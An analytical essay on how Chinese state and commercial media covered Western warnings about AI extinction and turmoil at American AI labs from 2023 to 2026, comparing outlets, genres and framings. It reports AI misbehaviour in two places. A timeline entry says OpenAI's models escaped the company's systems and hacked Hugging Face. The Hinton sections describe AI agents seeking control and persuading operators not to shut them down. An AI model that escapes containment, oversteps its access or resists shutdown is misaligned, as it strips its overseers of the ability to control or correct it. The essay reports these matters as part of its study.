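# How Chinese state media report Western warnings about AI extinction and turmoil at American AI labs

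## The events, the outlets and the three readings

Since 2023 scientists and executives in the West have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, or even end humanity. Chinese state media, the outlets that the party-state owns or runs, have reported these warnings in very different tones. In April 2023 *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, supported an American call to pause the training of large AI systems. In September 2026 the tabloid Global Times called an American proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook".

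Part of the difference between the two articles comes from the proposals. The 2023 letter made no demands concerning China, while the 2026 essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The newspapers' different owners and readers may also contribute, as may the kind of article each one printed.

### The Western events

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking labs to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
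- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google and began to speak freely about the dangers.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released the extinction statement, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within a week.
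- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes large developers publish their safety plans.
- February 2026: the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, after the company refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*.
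- May 2026: Anthropic published a policy paper advising Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI, as Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, described it.
- June 2026: in a further report, which Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarised, Anthropic argued that a pause would work only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped together and could verify it.
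- July 2026: OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.
- July 2026: more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.
- 8 September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and the news site Axios reported warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.
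- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the leading labs to slow down and asking Washington to tighten its export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- 13–14 September 2026: President Donald Trump brushed the calls aside, with the remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Who owns the outlets, and who reads them

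The first nine outlets in the table belong to the party-state. The last three are private companies, though foreign writers often quote them alongside the state outlets.

| Outlet | Owner | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | The central government (State Council) | Other Chinese newsrooms, which reprint its copy; also readers abroad |
| People's Daily | The Communist Party's Central Committee | Officials and Party members |
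| CCTV | China Media Group, under the Party's propaganda department | Television viewers across China |
| CGTN | China Media Group | Viewers abroad, in English and other languages |
| China Daily | The Party's propaganda department | Foreigners in China and abroad; Chinese readers of English |
| Global Times | People's Daily | Chinese edition: a mass readership with a taste for foreign affairs. English edition: foreigners |
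| Science and Technology Daily | The Ministry of Science and Technology | Researchers, engineers and science officials |
| The Paper | Shanghai United Media Group, a city-level state press group | Educated urban readers online |
| Yicai | Shanghai Media Group, the city's state broadcaster | Investors and business people |
| Guancha | Private company, Shanghai | Nationalist readers of political news and comment |
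| 36Kr | Private company, Beijing | Start-up founders and technology investors |
| AI Era | Private company, publishing mainly on the messaging app WeChat | People who work in AI or follow it closely |

Privately owned sites are still subject to censorship. Rules issued in 2017 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, bar private capital from funding the gathering of political news online, so commercial sites rely heavily on reprints, translations and opinion. In 2024 the regulator stressed that online media must produce "positive propaganda" about Chinese achievements, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism. A harsh article on Guancha is therefore evidence of what the censors tolerate and what its readers like, but poor evidence of what the government thinks.

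State outlets also differ from one another. In March 2025 Zhu Songchun, who runs a research institute in Beijing with ties to Peking University, told a technology forum that Chinese AI was exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Colville found Zhu's remarks in The Paper, the business outlet Caixin and the technology news site of the internet company Tencent, all of which he calls more market-oriented. Xinhua and People's Daily left them out. About two weeks later an institute at Peking University issued a "clarification" on Zhu's behalf, complaining that some media had misrepresented a closed-door talk. The Paper evidently has more freedom than People's Daily, though the clarification suggests that someone was unhappy with its coverage.

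### What kind of article it is

An editorial is an unsigned article that gives the newspaper's own view, and it is the best guide to the position a paper wants to be known for. Chinese papers usually label their editorials. Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026), which compared Chinese and American views of AI in July 2026, has the words "Global Times editorial" at the end of its headline and appeared in the paper's editorial section. A day later, the state-run portal China.com.cn (中国网) carried the Chinese text as *社评：“核能”还是“核武”？* (2026), where the first two characters, *sheping*, are the Chinese label for an editorial. China Daily also labels its editorials in English, as in *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026).

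Neither half of the opening contrast is a clear case by that standard. China Daily printed its 2023 commentary without a byline, but under "Opinion Line", a section that also holds signed columns such as Li Yang's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026). Sources differ on what to call the "Cold War playbook" article. A Reuters dispatch, printed in The Straits Times as *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), called it an editorial. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, called it a commentary in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). Stan (2026) also called it a commentary, in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and noted that it had circulated on WeChat. A Chinese text survives in a repost by another state newspaper, Beijing Daily (北京日报), titled *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本*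 (2026). The repost credits Global Times' social-media account and has neither a byline nor the *sheping* label. Reuters had some grounds for calling the article an editorial, since it is unsigned and went out in the paper's name, but it is less formal than the labelled editorial of July.

Even a labelled editorial in Global Times represents only the newspaper's position. Its parent, People's Daily, is an organ of the Communist Party, though Anadolu described Global Times itself that way. A statement from a named ministry or spokesman is better evidence of the government's position, and Amodei's essay drew both. The commerce ministry called it "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony, in remarks that Stan quotes from Global Times, and Anadolu reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman had warned against stoking fear and confrontation.

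A signed commentary represents its author's view first and the outlet's second. Liang Yilian and Hu Dingkun signed their attack on Anthropic's May paper, and Science and Technology Daily showed some approval by publishing it. The link between author and outlet is even looser for Hu Xijin, the best-known commentator on these events. The commercial portal Phoenix published one of his September posts, Hu Xijin (2026), *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make the frontier slowdown a cage for China's AI"), with a notice that a user had uploaded it and that Phoenix only provided storage. Foreign readers nonetheless tend to treat whatever he writes as the view of Global Times, which he edited until 2021.

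Much of the coverage relays foreign news reports. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried a Global Times summary of the Axios story about the three Anthropic researchers. The headline included the phrase "doomsday warning". The text, in Cowhig's translation, included both the fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade and the researchers' caveat that they saw no imminent high-level threat. Such a summary shows that editors thought the warning fit to publish, but gives little evidence of whether they believed it.

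Rewriting leaves more room for opinion. Guancha's (观察者网) *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) ("'Don't let China catch up': America's AI giants grow more hawkish") reworks a story from the British newspaper the Guardian about the AI industry's fear of China. It opens with the claim that an absurd narrative is spreading in America. It does not name the Guardian until some paragraphs later, so a Chinese reader could not easily tell where the British reporting began.

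Quoting experts is the most common device in Global Times' English news pages. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted three researchers, and the words "hostile" and "groundless" in its headline come from one of them, Xiang Ligang, an observer of telecoms and technology policy. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, attributed to "Chinese experts" the claim that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. The experts may well mean what they say, but the reporter chose whom to call and which sentence to put first, and the newspaper can print a strong charge without making it in its own name. The device can also convey milder views. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, opened one passage with the point that the winner of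 an AI race could not escape its dangers.

Reprinting can make an article seem more authoritative than it is. People's Daily Online republished the Global Times report on Amodei in English on 14 September and credited Global Times. Readers who miss the credit could mistake Xiang Ligang's descriptions for the judgement of the Party's central newspaper.

### English pages and Chinese readers

Most foreign accounts of Chinese opinion on AI draw on state outlets' English pages, because those are the pages their writers can read. The outlets produce these pages mainly for people outside China. The Chinese and English versions sometimes match, as with the July editorial on nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, but some points appear in only one language. Global Times praised Chinese society's tolerance of failure in technology after only six of 21 robots finished a half marathon in Beijing in April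 2025. Colville found the remark only in its English coverage.

China Daily's 2023 plea for a pause was in English, in a newspaper that few people in China read for news, so it cannot show that the Chinese public heard a state outlet endorse the pause letter. The 2026 "Cold War playbook" article was published in Chinese and reached foreigners afterwards, through Reuters and others. The two articles therefore differ in audience as well as date. A fairer comparison keeps to one newspaper and one language. Oddly, within three days in September 2026, Global Times gave its Chinese readers a fairly straight account of the Anthropic researchers' fears and then a denunciation of their chief executive's plan to act on such fears.

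### Three readings of a warning

Chinese state media repeatedly give three explanations for why Westerners issue these warnings. The headlines below are invented to show each explanation in its pure form.

In the sincere-concern reading, the people giving the warnings believe the danger is real, and others should heed them. An invented headline for this reading is "Leading scientists urge the world to act before AI slips out of control". China Daily's 2023 commentary comes close to this reading, since its writer accepted the letter's argument and called for the pause.

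On the hype reading, the warnings exaggerate AI's power in order to win attention, investment or favourable rules. An invented headline for this reading would be "Silicon Valley sells fear to raise its share price". Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) offered a version of it, arguing that the executives' real motive was to keep their hold on the market. It pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were also adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

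In the containment reading, warnings or safety rules serve an American effort to hold back Chinese AI. An invented headline illustrating it would be "Behind the talk of AI safety, a new lock on China's door". The "Cold War playbook" article uses this reading, and Amodei's essay provided material for it by pairing a request for a slowdown with one for tighter export controls.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Hype and sincerity conflict when applied to a single claim, because nobody can believe a claim while knowingly exaggerating it, but a company may be honest about one risk and exaggerate another. Containment is compatible with either. A person can fear losing control of AI and also think that the United States must stay ahead of China. For that person the two beliefs support each other, because a lead over China makes it safe to slow down. Guancha reported nearly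 this position from Amodei, that America could slow down only by an amount that left China no room to catch up.

Several Chinese writers openly combined the readings. Hu Xijin wrote on 14 September that he believed Amodei did want to remove the risks of AI, and that Amodei also meant the slowdown to be a cage for China. He called this one arrow for two birds. The evening before, in *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("America tried to suffocate China and suddenly lost its own breath", 2026), he had denied that Amodei had awakened to any responsibility towards humanity, but he accepted that the danger was real and wrote that American AI was showing signs of betraying its makers.

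Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay by Li Yuhua that the private technology site republished from WeChat, combined the hype and containment readings. Li argued that Anthropic wanted to turn its skill in safety into an industry standard and profit as the referee, that OpenAI needed relief from the cost of the computing race, and that Elon Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, wanted time for his own AI company to catch up. Li then argued that the whole affair would end as a trap for China, which would have to join a slowdown on American terms or take the blame for refusing.

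The "Cold War playbook" article granted that AI had brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and called these a problem for all humanity. Its foreign readers mostly missed this passage. The article objected to Amodei's remedy and his motives. An article can therefore fit entirely within the containment reading and still treat the danger as real, and a headline about American hegemony doesn't prove that a Chinese newspaper thinks the warnings are false.

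## How the pause letter and the extinction statement were reported in 2023

Several Chinese state newspapers took the pause letter seriously in the spring of 2023, and their articles are the best early evidence for the sincere-concern reading. In the same weeks, other articles, some of them in the same newspapers, presented the views of Chinese executives who opposed any pause. None of these articles accused the letter's American sponsors of trying to hold China back, though some executives said China needed to catch up.

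### What the two documents asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023 and became public about a week later. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also requested longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It did not call for an end to AI development in general, and it named no country.

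By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810. The best-known signatories were Western: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook; Elon Musk; and Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple. The most prominent mainland Chinese signatory was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines. Someone also signed as Xi Jinping. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that the institute removed that signature along with other fakes.

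In the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong explained why they had signed. Cai Hengjin, an AI researcher at Wuhan University, feared that people had only "a couple of years" before AI grew beyond their imagination, and said that nobody could simply pray for a stronger AI to have compassion for humans. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, had a more practical concern about coursework. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy.

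The extinction statement of 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was one sentence long and asked for much less than the pause letter. It did not call for a pause, set a deadline or make demands of any lab. Its preamble said the aim was to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Altman had not signed the pause letter, complaining that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The press release also mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" without naming them. TechNode, an English-language site that covers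 Chinese technology, identified three Chinese signatories: Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who had also signed the pause letter.

### First reports and the companies' objections

CGTN reported the pause letter neutrally in *Experts call to pause training AI models more powerful than GPT-4* (2023), a short item of 29 March with material from Reuters. The item gave the letter's main request, listed Musk, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, and explained that ChatGPT had set off a race between technology companies. It quoted nobody in China and made no recommendations.

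On 2 April CGTN returned to the letter with *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), adapted from a Reuters story. Four researchers whose work the letter cited had objected to it. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that the letter set priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

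Little in CGTN's text suggests that it chose this story to discredit the letter. CGTN kept the reply from Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who said that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. It also kept a defence of the letter by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. CGTN's page still describes the institute as primarily funded by Musk's foundation, but it took that error from Reuters, which corrected the description to "a major" donor in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Nothing in CGTN's version concerns China or American motives.

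Chinese companies objected for different reasons. On 30 March, Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, thought it was too early for Chinese companies to worry about risks because they needed about two years to reach GPT-4's level. He said China had to catch up because the technology would raise productivity and national competitiveness, and that the greatest risk to security was a lack of development. The newspaper also quoted Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher in Shanghai, who opposed any halt to technological progress.

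Global Times quoted two of the letter's questions but no Chinese supporters. The article ended with the science ministry's promise of strong support for AI and a remark by the minister, Wang Zhigang, about balancing development with ethics. The ministry had made its promise on 24 February, a month before the letter, so the promise was not an official response to it.

China Daily covered Zhou's objections on the same day. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) quoted only Zhou's post on the social network Weibo. A longer report by China Daily (2023) added comments from speakers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders on the island of Hainan. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, did not want AI development to stop or slow down, but did want AI to be "safe, controllable" and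 useful. Shen Dou of the search company Baidu said Chinese companies should act quickly rather than think too much. The economist Justin Yifu Lin told people to embrace technological change instead of worrying about it.

Most of these speakers had something to lose from a pause. Baidu had just launched its Ernie Bot, iFlytek was developing its own model, and 360 had shown some early work. They argued that they risked falling behind, and measured themselves against GPT-4, but they did not present the letter as an American manoeuvre. Even when explaining why China must not stop, Zhou called the worries premature rather than a ploy.

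### Newspapers that took the letter's side

Four days after those reports, China Daily published the commentary that supported a pause. Its unsigned writer described the letter as part of a longer effort to give AI human values, starting with the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a set of 23 guidelines with more than 2,000 signatories. The writer noted that more than 100 sets of AI principles had followed, implying that principles had not been enough. The commentary warned of "irreversible risks" and called a suspension of giant AI systems "the only way" to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable.

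That went further than the letter, which presented the pause as time to prepare better rules. China Daily's writer did not explain who should order the suspension or whether Chinese labs should join it, quoted no Chinese scientist and did not mention the United States. At the top of one web version, a photo caption contradicted the commentary by reporting that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause. The caption repeated the opening sentence of the newspaper's report from Boao. Another version, filed under China Daily's "Comment" heading, had no such caption.

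Ten days later Science and Technology Daily published a signed opinion article in English, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023). Gong reported the main objection to the letter, that it dwelt on hypothetical and distant risks, and then listed nearer ones such as misinformation, cheating by students and the use of ChatGPT in fraud. Gong also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied that this point had arrived. Gong ended by calling for more attention to AI laws "before it's too late".

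Gong's sources were all Western: Reuters, TIME, The Verge, the European police agency Europol, the head of an AI safety start-up, and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had signed the letter. Some of Gong's opinions also came from Western sources. The verdict that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit closely follows a remark Marcus made to Reuters, which Vice quoted, and the answer to OpenAI comes from the letter. Gong plainly agreed with the letter, but the article shows a Chinese journalist accepting a Western argument more than making an independent one. It does not mention competition between China and the United States.

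The strongest early evidence is in Chinese. On 12 May, Wenhui Bao (文汇报), a Shanghai daily from the same state press group as The Paper, gave a full page to the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. In a note, the editor asked whether humans might be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. In the main interview, *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), Shen Qiusha (2023) asked Zeng why he had signed the letter.

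Zeng answered that companies were rushing into large models while few explained how they would prevent the risks. He said people had begun to experiment too early and too aggressively. Six months was only a proposal and was better than no preparation, he said, but he did not think it was long enough to understand the dangers and guard against them. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. He said governing AI had changed from an optional exam question to a compulsory one.

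Zeng supported a pause although he did not think that existing systems were close to human intelligence. He called them tools that process information and seem intelligent but have no real understanding, and he worried that people were giving them responsibilities that only a person can bear.

The other report on the page, also by Shen, was calmer. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and afterwards find it too late or too costly to act. Liang conceded that AI was moving unusually fast but expected people to cope, as they had with cars by adding brakes and, a century later, airbags. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, attributed strange answers from chatbots to technical defects rather than self-awareness. He recommended technical checks such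 as tools for detecting AI-generated content, which his company sold.

At one point Shen's report softened the letter considerably, saying that the signatories were not anxious about AI surpassing human intelligence but feared for the meaning of human life and for social relations. A few lines earlier, Shen had quoted the letter's question about nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace us. Despite this misreading, the page carried a respected scientist's case for a pause, at length and in his own words. Neither the interview nor the report discussed rivalry with the United States, and the only arms race they mentioned was between companies.

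Chinese organizations outside the press also took an interest in the letter. Secrss, a Chinese information-security site, appended the letter's text to an article of 29 March and commented that AI research might indeed have fallen into an out-of-control race. On 7 April Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a bilingual vocabulary lesson on the controversy, drawn entirely from Western news reports. In its introduction, the center doubted that researchers or governments would agree to stop. Another Tsinghua institute posted Russell's argument for the letter as *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). University pages do not represent state media, but they show that educated Chinese readers could find the letter's case fairly easily.

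None of the articles above appeared in People's Daily, the newspaper that officials read, or came from Xinhua or CCTV. It is unclear how those three outlets covered the letter, so the sympathy in China Daily and Wenhui Bao does not show what the leadership thought.

### A survey of Chinese opinion

Zeng and three colleagues surveyed people in China about the letter and published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. They worked at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. By 4 April, less than a week after the letter appeared in the Chinese press, 566 people from most of China's provinces had completed the anonymous online questionnaire.

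The central question was whether respondents supported the pause. The numbers of people in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Support a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
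| Answer not given in the published results | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of some kind of pause outnumbered opponents 187 to 173. Many of those who thought a pause would be ineffective may have shared the fears behind it, so the result is a three-way split with no clear winner. This roughly matches the press coverage, which reported both the plea for a pause and the companies' refusal in the same weeks.

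The respondents agreed much more about regulation. When the researchers asked whether every large model used in social services should have a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, 90.81% said yes, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it didn't describe the framework or mention any drawbacks. Among all respondents, 86.04% expected continued work on large models to have a somewhat or very positive effect on society, and 84.1% expected such an effect on themselves.

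Support for a pause was lower among people who worked on AI, though more than 24% of them favoured the letter's version. The published text describes 45.71% in one place as the share of all opponents who build large models, and in another as the share of large-model builders who were opposed. The second version is almost certainly right, because 45.71% is 32 out of 70, and the 81.43% of the same group who wanted a mandatory framework is 57 out of 70. If so, the survey's evidence about China's model builders comes from about 70 people.

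Few written comments mentioned international competition. The researchers reported that 0.15% of participants considered large models dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. That is less than one person in a sample of 566, so the figure must be a mistake, though it presumably reflects one or two comments. Participants who described their fears mentioned loss of control, misuse, unemployment and the destruction of humanity.

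The sample does not represent the Chinese public. Of the respondents, 92.05% already knew about giant AI models, and the published account does not explain how the researchers recruited them. Zeng, the first author, had signed the letter, so his contacts and followers may have been more likely than others to take part. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that informed Chinese people disagreed about the letter, and that the Chinese signatories were not isolated in their views.

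### The extinction statement and the security meeting

On the day the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, Xi Jinping led a national security meeting in Beijing that also covered AI. Xinhua reported that the meeting urged "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security" and better security governance of internet data and AI. Beijing Youth Daily wrote of a need to assess potential risks, take precautions and ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable. Both accounts appear in a news report that FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, reposted.

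That foreign report linked the two events by saying that the statements from Beijing "followed" the scientists' warning. The passages it quoted from the Chinese outlets do not mention the warning. The meeting is also unlikely to have been a response, because the Center for AI Safety issued its press release from San Francisco, 15 hours behind Beijing, and officials do not usually set the agenda for a meeting of that rank at short notice.

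The scientists' warning and the meeting shared a date, but their subjects overlapped only partly. The scientists were concerned with human survival, while the meeting discussed AI together with political security, which in Chinese official usage means above all the security of Communist Party rule. An official who wants AI to be controllable may be worried about a machine that escapes its makers or a chatbot that criticises the Party, and Beijing Youth Daily's phrase covers both. The meeting shows that China's leaders saw AI as a source of risk at the time, but not that they believed it could cause extinction.

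Chinese readers could learn about the statement from the commercial press. On 3 June Fortune's Chinese edition published a translation of Bove's (2023) report on the statement and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. The translation included some critics' view that executives talked about extinction to distract people from the harm AI was already doing. As in CGTN's Reuters story, the criticism came from Western sources, concerned present harms and company motives, and did not mention China. It is unclear how Xinhua, People's Daily and CCTV treated either the statement or the letter.

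### Whether support for a pause was cheap

Some foreign commentators were suspicious of Chinese scientists' reasons for wanting a pause. In *Halting AI*, an article for the Indian news site Firstpost, Das (2023) accused them of sharing an "ulterior motive" with Musk. Das argued that Musk wanted time to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and that China would also welcome a delay because, cut off from the best chips, it could hardly produce a model better than GPT-4. In April, Fortune (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among those who had said a pause would only benefit China.

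The suspicion reverses the containment reading, with China as the country that hides its strategy behind a safety warning. Das based it on China's situation. The article repeated the scientists' reasons as reported in the South China Morning Post, about runaway progress and students' homework, and offered no evidence that any of them had a different reason. It also generalized from a few academics to "the Chinese", although the most prominent Chinese companies had rejected a pause the week before.

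The companies' position is hard for the theory to explain. A pause at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI while leaving Baidu, iFlytek and 360 free to continue. Chinese companies had the most to gain from such a pause, so a purely strategic executive would have praised the letter. Du Lan and Zhou Hongyi criticized it instead. They may have feared that a pause abroad would encourage strict rules at home, or they may have disliked any suggestion that large models were dangerous.

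Still, Das was right about who would have stopped first. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, and that six months would not be long enough for others to catch up. If Zhou's estimate of a two-year gap was correct, a six-month American pause would have cut the gap to about eighteen months without slowing any Chinese lab. China Daily and Science and Technology Daily therefore risked very little by agreeing with the letter, especially in English.

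China did propose limits on its own AI companies that spring. On 11 April its internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to pass an official security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Fortune contrasted these "self-limitations" with Schmidt's claim that China would race ahead. *A Red Flag*, a note in a Harvard law journal, went further and described the final rules, which took effect in August, as a deliberate slowing of generative AI within China.

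The rules contradict the claim that Beijing would never restrain its own companies, but they are weak evidence of concern about extinction. The Harvard note attributed them mainly to internal political reasons. Liang Zheng, in Wenhui Bao, summarised the draft as requiring reliable training data, notice to users about AI-generated content, and legal responsibility for harm. The pause letter asked labs to stop training more powerful models for a time, and none of these requirements would make them do so.

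Zeng Yi's support is harder to dismiss as asking nothing of Chinese labs. He thought six months was too short, and he criticised AI companies in general, including Chinese ones. Zhou estimated that Chinese labs would reach GPT-4's level in about two years, so a pause that lasted that long would have applied to them too. The 32 people in the survey who wanted to suspend all large-model research were asking for even more, since a suspension would have stopped the Chinese labs immediately.

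## How Geoffrey Hinton's warnings were reported

Chinese outlets have reported Geoffrey Hinton's warnings since May 2023, almost always with respect. He shared the fears expressed in the pause letter but did not think anyone would pause AI development. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. In 1986 he co-wrote a famous paper on back-propagation, the method these networks use to correct their errors. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

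Hinton's central argument is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more control, so a system cleverer than people may seek control even though nobody asked it to. In a New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), he described the research problem as how to prevent AI from ever wanting to take control, and added that "nobody knows the answer". This danger comes from the AI itself and is separate from the danger of a criminal or government misusing an obedient AI, though news reports often treat the two as one.

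### The departure from Google

According to the German broadcaster DW, Hinton said on Twitter at the start of May 2023 that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

CGTN's *AI could pose 'more urgent' threat than climate change* (2023), published on 7 May, reran a Reuters interview. It kept the gravest parts of Hinton's message, including the possibility of machines taking control of the planet and his view that the risk to human existence was close enough to require hard work immediately. It also kept his opinion that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". The article did not explain why a machine would try to take control, and it quoted no Chinese experts.

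Wenhui Bao's full page on the pause letter and Hinton's departure expressed more sympathy and more doubt. Its reporter, Shen Qiusha, compared Hinton's state of mind to that of Alfred Nobel and Albert Einstein late in life. She noted that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award had reacted differently to the letter: Yoshua Bengio signed, Yann LeCun opposed it, and Hinton, then a Google vice-president, said nothing. She also reported Hinton's remark that people at least know cutting carbon emissions would help with climate change, whereas nobody knows where to start with AI.

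Shen then cited Chinese experts who doubted that the models were intelligent. Liang Zheng compared intelligence to a sphere, on which the Go-playing program AlphaGo was a pinpoint and large language models were only the outer layer. Zeng Yi said the models had no concept of "I" and so could not take another person's point of view. Shen wrote that many technical people thought of ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot" and did not consider the situation critical.

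Liang's objection concerns how soon the danger might arrive. Zeng's objection does not answer Hinton's main argument, because a system can pursue a goal, and benefit from more control, without any sense of self. Shen's report left out the argument about control, so readers of Wenhui Bao could hardly have noticed that Zeng had not answered it. The newspaper presented Hinton as a great scientist with a troubled conscience and let local experts reassure its readers.

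### The Beijing talk and the Nobel Prize

In June 2023, Hinton spoke by video to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. It is unclear how state media reported the talk. At the end of that month, CGTN's American service published a short video report, *'Godfather of AI' warns of existential threats from AI* (Williams, 2023). Its introductory text described AI as a technology that could end humanity "in the wrong hands". This wording shifts the warning from AI itself to the people who use it, although the text began by mentioning films in which robots rule the world.

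When Hinton and the American physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, headlined its report *Scientists sound AI alarm after winning Physics Nobel* (2024). On the mainland, Fortune's Chinese edition translated an American article that called Hinton a walking paradox and likened him to Prometheus and Cassandra. It also compared him to Einstein and Nobel, as Shen had done the year before, and included his fear that machines might become cleverer than people and decide to take over. Fortune's Chinese edition is a commercial publication and RTHK serves Hong Kong, so neither report shows whether mainland state outlets mentioned Hinton's fears alongside his prize.

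### The visit to Shanghai

Hinton made his first public appearance in China in July 2025, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Shortly before, he and more than 20 other experts had signed a consensus statement on AI safety, also in Shanghai. In his speech on 26 July, he asked whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence.

Yicai published a detailed account of the speech, Jin and Qian (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Hinton told the conference that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will want more control for both purposes. He said people could not then simply switch them off, because the agents would persuade their operators not to, as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to the owner of a pet tiger cub, who must either train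 it not to attack or get rid of it, and said people cannot get rid of AI. Jin and Qian added that Hinton had earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. He had also suggested devoting at least a third of computing resources to keeping AI in line with human intentions.

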